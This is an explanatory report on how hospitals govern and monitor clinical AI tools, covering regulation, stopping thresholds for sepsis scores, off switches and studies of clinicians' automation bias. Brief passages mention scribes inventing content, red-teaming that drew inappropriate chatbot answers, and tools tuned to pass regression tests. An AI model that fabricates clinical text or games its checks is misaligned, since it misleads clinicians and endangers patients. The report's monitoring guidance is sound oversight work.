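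It is often hard to tell whether an AI tool is a device at all. Federal law exempts some decision-support software, broadly where clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The FDA authorised one sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, as a device in 2024, but hospitals have used other sepsis scores without such authorisation. Even when a tool is clearly a device, someone has to connect the patient's injury to the software, which is hard if the fault was an alert that never appeared.

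Committees have also relied on federal rules for information about the tools they buy. ONC certifies health IT products, and hospitals need certified records software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Until now, the makers of certified software have had to supply a "model card" with any predictive tool included in it. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the card included the tool's intended use, its known risks, the data behind it and how the developer validated it.

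ONC has now dropped this requirement. Its *HTI-5 Final Rule*, published on 28 October 2026, removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, instead of the 34 ONC proposed removing in December 2025. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule still abolishes the model-card requirements and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

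ONC justified its proposal by citing developers, who said most clinical users did not engage with the information. That may well be true, since a nurse with a deteriorating patient is unlikely to open a document about training data. The card is better suited to the governance committee, which needs it before the tool reaches the ward. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would shift the work of vetting AI onto them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC may return to the subject in its next rule, HTI-6, but has not committed to new transparency requirements.

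Developers can still publish model cards, and hospitals can still demand them by contract. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their software agreements for this reason. It also reports that commenters fear developers will charge extra for features the rule no longer requires. Small hospitals that get all their models from their EHR supplier probably have the most to lose, because they have little bargaining power.

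State laws mostly concern disclosure and who makes the final decision. Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed the message. California's SB 1120 prohibits denying care as medically unnecessary on the basis of AI alone, but it applies to health insurers, not hospitals. Texas's SB 1188, passed in 2025, lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell the patient. As enacted, none of the three laws specifies when a hospital must stop using a tool. States amend such laws often, so hospitals need to check the current text. A health system operating in several states may need different procedures in each.

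### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act governs how companies design "high-risk" systems, which will include most AI medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the hospital to use the tool according to the instructions, monitor it, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Authority matters because a doctor who can ignore one output but cannot get the tool stopped has only part of the power that oversight requires. If the hospital has reason to think that the tool may present a risk to health or safety even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend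 use and inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the national authority.

Hospitals do not have to do any of this yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices.

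The August 2028 date will apply to most clinical tools. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* specifies that this date covers AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment, so the date would normally cover image triage tools and sepsis scores sold as medical devices. The December 2027 date applies to emergency patient triage systems, which Annex III lists by name, and to tools that help public bodies decide who is eligible for healthcare services. Both dates might apply to a tool that ranks patients arriving in an emergency department, so its hospital would be wise to prepare for the earlier one. Neither date probably applies to an AI scribe that only writes up consultations.

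The Act may not cover older tools at all. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Legal 500's account adds that this test applies to each type and model, so Article 26 may not cover an established product that a hospital buys in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have a separate deadline, which the original Act set at 2 August 2030. Whether a hospital ever has to suspend an older tool under the Act may therefore depend on whether it counts as a public authority.

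Mondaq's outlook reports that the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the AI Act's requirements will give way to existing medical device law, and that they will do so only where device law protects patients at least as well. Device law mainly regulates manufacturers and contains little on how hospitals should supervise software, so the duties in Article 26 seem less likely to give way than those on design and testing.

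Until the new dates, hospitals depend mainly on national law. In Germany, for example, professional users of medical devices must already report suspected serious incidents and must not use a device with a defect that could endanger patients.

### England's clinical safety standard

DCB0160 is the NHS standard for organisations in England that deploy health IT, and its companion, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. Both cover health software in general, so a hospital does not have to decide first whether a tool counts as AI.

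Under DCB0160, each hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. The hospital keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients and what the hospital is doing about each. It also writes a clinical safety case, an evidence-based argument that the software is safe enough for its intended use. After launch, the hospital must monitor the software, record incidents and revise its assessment if the risks change.

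The standard also covers decommissioning. Before removing a system, a hospital has to assess the risks of doing so, such as nurses having come to rely on an alert and no longer making the checks it replaced. Neither the Joint Commission's guidance nor Article 26 of the AI Act deals with this.

DCB0160 is less helpful on how to tell that a tool has become unsafe. The current text dates from 2018 and was written on the assumption that risks change mainly when somebody changes the software or how staff use it. A model's performance can drift even when neither changes. The standard sets no minimum accuracy or timetable for retesting. The hospital also has to decide whether the clinical safety officer can switch off a tool without further approval.

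NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so hospitals should confirm which version is in force. In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission is due to report in 2026. For now, hospital staff can report suspected device faults to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, but manufacturers have the legal duty to report serious incidents to the agency.

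### When a ward suspects that a sepsis score is missing patients

Suppose nurses on one ward notice that three patients in a month developed sepsis while their scores stayed low, and that one of the three needed intensive care. The hospital's duties depend on where it is and, in the EU, also on when this happens.

| Place | Must it investigate? | Must it report? | Must it stop using the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
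| United States | Yes, as part of Medicare's general requirement to analyse adverse events | Yes, if the score is a medical device and may have contributed to a death or serious injury | No specific federal duty |
| EU, before August 2028 | Depends mainly on national law | Depends mainly on national law | Depends mainly on national law |
| EU, from August 2028, if the Act covers the tool | Yes, through its duty to monitor | Yes, to the provider and the authority, if it has reason to suspect a risk or a serious incident has occurred | Yes, if it has reason to suspect a risk |
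| England | Yes, by reassessing the hazard and updating the log | Through NHS incident reporting; Yellow Card reports are voluntary | Only if it judges the risk unacceptable and cannot reduce it |

In the United States, the hospital would probably have to report the case of the patient in intensive care to the manufacturer if the score is a device and the missing alert may have delayed treatment. It would also have to consider Section 1557 if the score seemed to miss sepsis mainly in one group, although three patients are far too few to show a pattern. The hospital might have to rely on its contract to find out how often, and in which patients, the developer expected the score to miss sepsis.

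Even the EU's duty to suspend leaves the hardest judgement to the hospital. Under EU law, a product presents a risk when the danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose, but no rule converts that into a number of missed patients. Sepsis scores miss some patients even when working normally. The University of Michigan set its threshold for Epic's model to catch 60% of cases, and a tool with that sensitivity would miss about three patients in every eight. If a ward had eight sepsis cases in a month and the tool missed three, that is roughly what the hospital accepted when it chose the threshold. Three misses in four cases would look much worse, but the same tool would still miss at least three of four about 18% of the time by chance.

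Suspending the score at the first suspicion of a fault would deprive some patients of a useful warning if the score was catching most cases, but waiting for firm evidence could leave a faulty score running for months. The American, European and English rules all allow a hospital to decide in advance how many misses, out of how many cases, will trigger a review or a pause, but none requires it.

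## Setting stopping conditions and checking a tool in use

A stopping condition is a result or event, fixed in advance, that obliges the hospital to review, pause or withdraw a tool. The law leaves the thresholds to the hospital, and the best time to choose them is before launch. Once a tool is running, the people who asked for it have a reason to explain away bad results. A committee with no agreed limit then has to argue about which results are bad enough to act on while the tool stays in use.

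Published research offers little help with setting numerical limits. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of how health services oversee AI after its development. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring, but the paper found that limits and responses to a breach were little standardised, and that there was little evidence from tools in routine use. Makers seldom provide this guidance either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

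### What to decide before launch

IHI's *AI Monitoring* recommends that hospitals, at a minimum, check each tool at fixed intervals, specify which measures staff must report, and set limits that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep the tool. IHI wants the measures to cover the model's accuracy, the effect on patients, and whether clinicians use the tool as intended. An accurate model doesn't help patients if clinicians ignore it. The effect on patients is the most expensive to measure because it requires linking each prediction to what later happened, and IHI admits that most health systems lack the staff and money to do this fully. In practice, a hospital will probably check accuracy and use every month, and patient outcomes less often.

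*Monitor for value*, a guide from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), adds daily checks on the data going into the model. These can give the earliest warning of a problem. If the laboratory renames a blood test and the model stops receiving the result, the technical owner can see the gap the same day, whereas the loss of accuracy may take weeks to show.

The hospital also has to set review dates. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, proposes weekly or monthly reviews, plus extra ones after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a software update. Fixed dates are useful because a tool's performance may decline too gradually to prompt an extra review. Joyce and colleagues would monitor low-risk tools through simple user feedback and occasional reviews, which leaves more time for the tools that can do the most harm.

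In this invented example of a set of stopping conditions, a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, 70 of whom have or develop sepsis. It plans to introduce a sepsis-alert tool that raises at most one alert per patient. In local tests, the tool had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. The committee approves the following plan.

| Measure | Expected | Stopping condition | Who is told, and the first step |
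|---|---|---|---|
| Scores calculated without recent vital signs or blood results | 5% | More than 15% on any day | Technical owner investigates that day |
| Number of alerts | 135 a month | More than 160 in a month | Clinical owner looks for the cause |
| PPV | 31% | Below 20% in any month | Committee reviews the tool within a week |
| Sensitivity | 60% | Below 50% over three months | Committee reviews the tool within a week |
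| Alerts on the wrong patient's record | None | One confirmed case | On-call lead pauses the tool at once |

The committee needs limits on both PPV and sensitivity, because the tool owner could raise the PPV by making the tool alert only for the sickest patients, and it would then miss more of the others. A single missed case of sepsis is not a stopping condition, because the tool will miss 28 patients a month even when it works as expected. One alert on the wrong record is enough to stop the tool, however, because it points to a technical fault that could affect any patient.

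### The off switch, the fallback and the contract

Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now design a tool's off switch before launch. Staff should also test the switch, preferably at night, to check whether the person on call has the right access and how long the alerts take to disappear. A sepsis score may feed a pop-up, a ward dashboard and a list used by emergency response nurses, so turning off the pop-up would still leave the score on the dashboard and the list.

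With many predictive tools, the hospital can hide the alerts while the model keeps calculating scores in the background. This protects staff from bad advice and gives the people investigating the fault fresh data. An agent needs an off switch that also cancels any messages or requests it has prepared but not yet sent.

Joyce and colleagues recommend planning a substitute workflow for when a tool goes offline. In place of a sepsis alert, nurses could check every patient's vital signs against a written list at set times. The ward should rehearse this for a shift, because nurses who joined after the tool arrived may never have screened patients without it, and the extra checks may need more staff than the night rota provides.

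A hospital can also lose a tool without choosing to. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* describes a bill in the US Congress that would force AI developers to restrict or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work depending on such a model could stop overnight. The bill may never become law, but an ordinary outage at a supplier would have the same effect on a clinic that uses an AI scribe for every note. If several tools rely on the same model, they will fail together, so the hospital's inventory should record which model each one uses.

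The contract determines how much of this the hospital can do. The vendor has to announce a version change early enough for the hospital to test the new version before using it with patients, and the hospital needs the right to go back to the old one. DiMe advises hospitals to treat a retrained model as a new clinical tool and validate it as they did the original.

Exit terms are just as important. A hospital that owes three more years of fees whatever the results has a financial reason to leave a poor tool running. A hospital can ask for the right to end the contract if the tool breaches an agreed limit, for help removing it, and for a copy of its past scores. If the vendor supplies only the alerts and not the scores, the hospital cannot work out whether a different threshold would have done better.

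### Reading the monthly figures

In its first month, the invented tool performs as expected. It flags 42 of the 70 patients with sepsis and 93 of the 930 without it. Some months later, its sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 40% and its specificity from 90% to 85%.

| | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 42 | 28 |
| False alerts | 93 | About 140 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the tool missed | 28 | 42 |
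| PPV | 31% | 17% |

The later PPV is below the limit of 20%, so the committee has to review the tool. The number of alerts has also risen, from 135 to about 168. Staff can count alerts before anyone knows which patients had sepsis, so this rise could have been the first warning.

Before acting, the committee will want to know whether the fall could be chance. For a PPV of p based on n alerts, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is:

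p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

With a PPV of 31% and 135 alerts, the margin is about 8 percentage points either way. If the tool had not changed, its monthly PPV would fall below 20% less than once in 300 months, so a breach is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to prove that the true PPV is now below 20%. The later month's interval runs from about 11% to 22%, and the hospital would need about three such months of data to bring the whole interval below the limit. By then the tool would have missed 42 more patients with sepsis than it would have at its original sensitivity. Because patients would be harmed while the committee waited for proof, the example requires a review after one month's estimate.

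A hospital a tenth the size gets only 13 or 14 alerts a month, so the margin of error on its monthly PPV is about 25 points either way. An unchanged tool would breach the same limit by chance in about one month in six. If the tool declined as the larger hospital's did, its monthly PPV would still reach 20% about three times in ten. The small hospital needs ten months to collect as much data as the larger one collects in a month. The same is true of any group that makes up a tenth of the larger hospital's patients, such as speakers of a particular language, so checks for bias usually need longer periods than checks on the whole hospital.

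Small hospitals can pool their results with others that use the same version of the tool, as some do through the American College of Radiology's registry. Pooling is most useful for finding faults that affect every hospital, because a good average can hide one hospital where the tool has failed. If a hospital has only seven patients with sepsis a month, a doctor can also read all their charts to look for missed alerts.

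PPV can fall because fewer patients have sepsis, even if the tool works as well as before. Suppose only 40 of the larger hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis one month, and sensitivity and specificity are still 60% and 90%. The tool gives 24 true alerts and 96 false ones, and the PPV drops to 20%. The committee therefore has to check sensitivity and specificity before it concludes that the tool has become worse.

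False alarms also add up. A hospital that checks ten tools every month on five measures each, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each measure, should expect one about every two months. Control charts can help staff avoid overreacting by plotting a measure over time and marking the range within which it normally varies, so that they investigate only unusual results. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* warns that many of these methods come from manufacturing, where the data are much more uniform. Hospital data can also change with the seasons, such as when influenza cases rise.

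The same paper suggests checking a tool against an earlier outcome when the one it predicts is slow to arrive. For example, if a tool predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, the hospital can check how well its scores predict survival at five days. A change in that result is an early sign of trouble, though the final judgement still has to wait for the 30-day figures.

Dolin and colleagues go further and argue for formal statistical tests, with one test for changes in the data and another for loss of performance. Separate tests are useful because either problem can occur without the other. A hospital may start to admit younger patients without making the tool less accurate, or a new treatment may make the tool's predictions wrong even though the patients look the same as before. However, this is a position paper, and IHI found that most organisations still rely on manual audits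 and periodic reviews, partly because no ready-made software does all the monitoring they need.

All these calculations depend on how the hospital decides who had sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. It applied three established definitions to the same patients. At alert thresholds chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity, PPV was 11.4% under Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most, 6.8% under one based on Medicare's quality measure, and 5.9% under one designed for national surveillance. The tool would therefore have met a minimum PPV of 10% under Sepsis-3 but not under the other two. The hospital has to specify the definition in its stopping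 condition and must not change that definition halfway through the year.

### Why a good ranking score can hide poor alerts

IHI describes a readmission model for people with heart failure that was wrong about most of the patients it flagged. Its AUROC was above the usual standard, and the problem emerged only when the oversight committee asked how often its alerts were correct.

Both results can be true because they concern different patients. AUROC compares every patient who returned with every patient who did not, and many of those comparisons are easy because many patients are plainly at low risk. Alerts concern only the patients above the threshold, many of whom will stay at home despite being just as frail as those who will return. Unlike PPV, AUROC also does not depend directly on how common the outcome is.

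In Dutta and colleagues' study, the sepsis model had a high AUROC of 0.94 under the Medicare-based definition, yet about 93% of the patients it flagged at the chosen threshold did not have sepsis. Only 1.2% of all patients did. The overall AUROC also hid weaker ranking among sicker patients, because about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and these patients were fairly easy to rank. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. A ward that receives those patients should judge the tool on them, at the threshold the ward uses.

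### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

The best-known test of a sepsis tool concerned the first version of Epic's model, which many hospitals were still using in 2025. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores with whether each patient developed sepsis, which they identified from national surveillance criteria or from billing codes combined with clinical signs. They found sepsis in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

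The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's own figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12% at the hospital's alert threshold. The model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. The invented tool performs better than Epic's model even after its decline.

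The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to deal with about 38 flagged stays for each one. A hospital can calculate this ratio for its own tool. It is a better measure than PPV of whether the alerts give staff new information.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first was a weighted formula with the same weights at every hospital, and its inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. The second combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own records. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients for their 2026 study, with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. PPV was 7% to 14% for the first version and 13% to 26% for the second. This is fairer than comparing the 2021 results with the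 newer ones, because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

For patients it correctly flagged, the second version also gave useful notice, typically alerting 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. Dutta and colleagues' results were similar, with a PPV of 20% at 60% sensitivity. The newer model is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number but would not make the remaining alerts accurate enough to act on without further checks.

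According to Epic, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A committee should therefore check which version its hospital has before relying on either set of results.

### When a useful alert looks false

A sepsis alert is supposed to change what happens to the patient, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the alert was right. Suppose that in one month the invented tool correctly warns about 42 patients, and early treatment stops 16 of them from meeting the definition of sepsis. The records will count those 16 alerts as false, giving 26 true alerts and 109 false ones. The resulting PPV of 19% would breach the committee's limit, even though the tool had helped those 16 patients.

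Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments confounding medical interventions and propose handling them with causal inference, a set of statistical methods for estimating what would have happened without the treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends building the treatment into the model from the start, so that it predicts a patient's outcome under a particular course of care. Data from randomised trials suit this best. Ordinary records can also work, but only if analysts adjust for the differences between patients who received the treatment and those who did not. This adjustment will often be incomplete, because a nurse's sense that something is wrong may influence treatment without ever appearing in the record.

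An alert can also cause the opposite error by prompting orders that later count as evidence of sepsis. The two errors may not cancel out. Most hospitals will have to rely on simpler checks, each covering only part of the problem.

In a silent run, the model calculates scores but nobody treating the patients sees them. Dutta and colleagues ran a model this way for more than five months before Mass General Brigham considered using its alerts. Because staff could not react to the scores, the results gave a clean baseline for later comparison, although doctors were still preventing some cases on their own judgement. The researchers also checked performance every week and found no drift. A silent run cannot show how staff will respond to the alerts.

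A tool is harder to test silently after launch. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals depended on sepsis alerts for patient care, so the new version's alerts stayed on while the old version ran in the background.

A hospital can create a comparison group by introducing the tool one ward at a time, in random order if possible, and calculating scores that staff can't see on the wards still waiting. If PPV falls on all the wards, the model or the patients have probably changed. If it falls only where staff see the alerts, and fewer patients there develop sepsis, early treatment is a more likely explanation. Comparing the same wards before and after launch is easier but less reliable. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of an Epic sepsis alert in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. The study identified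 sepsis from billing codes. Staff looking harder for sepsis will record milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves.

Chart review can help with individual cases. Clinicians read a sample of the apparently false alerts and judge whether an infection was developing and whether the alert led to treatment. They should also read some charts of patients who had no alert, to look for sepsis cases the tool missed. It helps if reviewers do not know the tool's scores, and if two of them read some of the same charts, since doctors often disagree about sepsis. Reviewers can also use charts to check the data. Dutta and colleagues read 35 randomly chosen records to confirm that their automated searches were identifying sepsis correctly.

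### Monitoring language-model tools

For AI scribes and other tools that write text, DiMe suggests measuring how often the tool invents content and how closely its text matches a reference. IHI considers the methods immature and, for now, mainly asks each team to define how it will monitor the tool rather than vaguely promise to do so. Jeff Gautney, chief information officer at Rush, a Chicago health system, explains in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems* that clinicians expect IT to give the same output for the same input. A language model may give different outputs, so a single successful test is weak evidence that it works reliably.

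The most direct check is for clinicians to compare a random sample of notes with the recordings. The main limit is sample size, because a small sample can rule out common errors but not rare ones. If reviewers read 100 notes and find no invented statements, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be 300 faulty notes a month in a hospital that produces 10,000. Reviewers can improve their chances of finding rare errors by adding a sample of high-risk notes, such as those that change a drug dose. They should report the two samples separately, because the high-risk one would distort the overall error rate. Neither sample can be checked if the vendor deletes recordings as soon as it has written the note, so the contract has to allow time for review.

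Clinicians' edits provide information about every note with almost no extra work. If doctors in one clinic suddenly start rewriting much more of each draft, something has probably gone wrong. A fall in edits is harder to interpret, because the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them. The time before signing can help distinguish the two, since a doctor who signs a two-page note after five seconds has not read it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists the time staff take to process outputs among its warning signals. Edits also reveal little about omissions, which clinicians often fail to notice, so the hospital still needs the sampled review. Reports from staff are another signal.

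For tools that answer patients' questions, DiMe recommends red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe answers. It cites a test in which 20% of 1,504 responses from three GPT models were inappropriate. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. DiMe also notes that the testers included no patients, who are more likely than clinicians to spot confusing language.

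Because clinicians have limited time to read notes, a hospital may use a second language model to grade the scribe's notes. The second model can grade every note, but the hospital then has two systems to monitor. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) explains how to tell which system has changed when the grades change. Suppose the share of notes that pass falls from 95% to 88% in a week. The scribe may have become worse, or the grading model's developer may have updated it. Staff can have the grading model mark a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already assessed. If its marks on those notes differ from its earlier marks, the grading model has changed.

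The fixed set cannot show whether the grading model still works for the patients the hospital sees now, so clinicians also have to review recent notes. If the grading model can block notes before anyone sees them, the sample should include both blocked and accepted notes. Otherwise, the hospital will not discover that it is blocking good ones. Agreement between the two models is poor evidence of safety, because a grading model whose instructions omit some kind of harm will pass notes that contain it.

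Hospitals should check vendor updates with a regression set, a collection of past cases that includes some the tool once got wrong. Before a new version goes live, staff should run it on the whole set and compare the results with the old version's. They should run each case several times, since the text can vary, and withhold the set from the vendor so that nobody can tune the tool to pass. A scribe's vendor may build its product on another company's model, and a change to that model can alter the notes even if the vendor has changed nothing. The contract should require notice of changes to both the product and the underlying model. Running the set every month may catch changes that nobody announced.

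## Knowing when staff will accept a wrong output

Monthly monitoring finds a fault only after a tool has produced some bad outputs. Until then, hospitals mostly rely on a rule that a clinician must check each output before acting on it. The rule makes the clinician responsible for errors but does not help them find any. To catch a wrong output, the clinician needs time and something to compare it with, and they may lack both on a busy ward.

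The rule also covers only part of the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where clinicians follow wrong advice even though they have information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. An omission can happen when a sepsis score stays low and no alert appears, because the nurse then has nothing to check.

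### The intensive-care simulation

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how often doctors would stop unsafe AI recommendations. In a simulated ward in London, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 intensive-care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluids and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses presented as an AI tool's recommendation, though the researchers had written them. The doctor could revise their own doses, and then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme doses of fluids, the vasopressor or both.

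Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations in the paper's abstract is 92%, which includes cases where the doctor didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. A senior doctor, if available, would probably have stopped it. Without that help, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the doctors, recorded about 37% more glances at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe. The doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but they did not look more at the tool's explanations or go back to the chart and monitor to find the problem. Senior and junior doctors stopped similar shares of the unsafe advice, although juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%). In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse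 argued against the doctor's decision, and two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe recommendation changed their minds and let it through.

The conditions made errors fairly easy to catch. The doctors were under no time pressure, had chosen their own doses before seeing the tool's, and knew that nobody had yet tested it on current patients. The danger of the unsafe doses was also obvious. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels when other doctors tried out the cases. The 29% is harder to interpret because experts disagree on the best doses in sepsis and the doctors' own first choices varied widely. Some of those who stopped a safe recommendation may simply have preferred a different treatment.

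### Doctors given faulty language-model advice

A language model's mistakes can be subtler than an extreme dose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and judging their output (protocol in Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025, *Trust or Verify?*). The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

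About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Their first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the drop in scores on those cases was probably larger than the average difference. Because every doctor had access to the model, the trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice.

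The same team tested a remedy a year later in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were faulty. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings probably work best when the models make different mistakes, because an error they all share would get a green light. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, so the other models were more likely to spot them than a mistake that all the models make.

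In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied language model advice that came with sources. Each of 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions alone, then saw the model's answer and the texts it cited, and could change their own answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

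Doctors caught fewer of the model's errors when they thought its citations supported it. When the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model. If they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so doctors who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Even so, a hospital should not assume that adding references to a tool will help staff catch its mistakes.

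### Why clinicians accept wrong outputs

Automation bias was well known before hospitals used language models. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked radiologists to read breast scans alongside suggested ratings from an AI tool. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists took part and 12 of 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

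An AI tool can also mislead staff by failing to flag an abnormality. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at those scans.

Staff may also accept wrong advice when it comes from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. Part of the problem may be that people are less likely to work out their own answer once they have been given one, whatever its source.

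Time pressure can make these errors worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with a threshold of 25%. Across 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side 38 times (about 7%) and from the wrong side to the right side 29 times. The rate of moves to the wrong side was about the same under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. The sample was too small for formal statistical tests, so this result is tentative.

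Fluent wording may also lead staff to accept a wrong output, though there is less direct evidence for this. Sarah Preum, a computer scientist, says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." Clinicians often take hesitant or muddled wording as a sign that a colleague is unsure, but a language model may write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) treats this as a concern that still needs testing. The experiments with faulty advice did not compare fluent errors with clumsily worded ones, so they do not settle the question.

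Clinicians also need information from outside the tool to check its output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. A doctor can compare an AI scribe's note with their memory of the consultation, but a nurse starting a shift with an AI summary of the chart may not have met the patient. The nurse can then check the summary only by reading the chart, which takes up the time the summary was meant to save.

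Checking can work well when clinicians have something to compare the output with. The review *For the record*, which covers software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, though omissions were harder to find.

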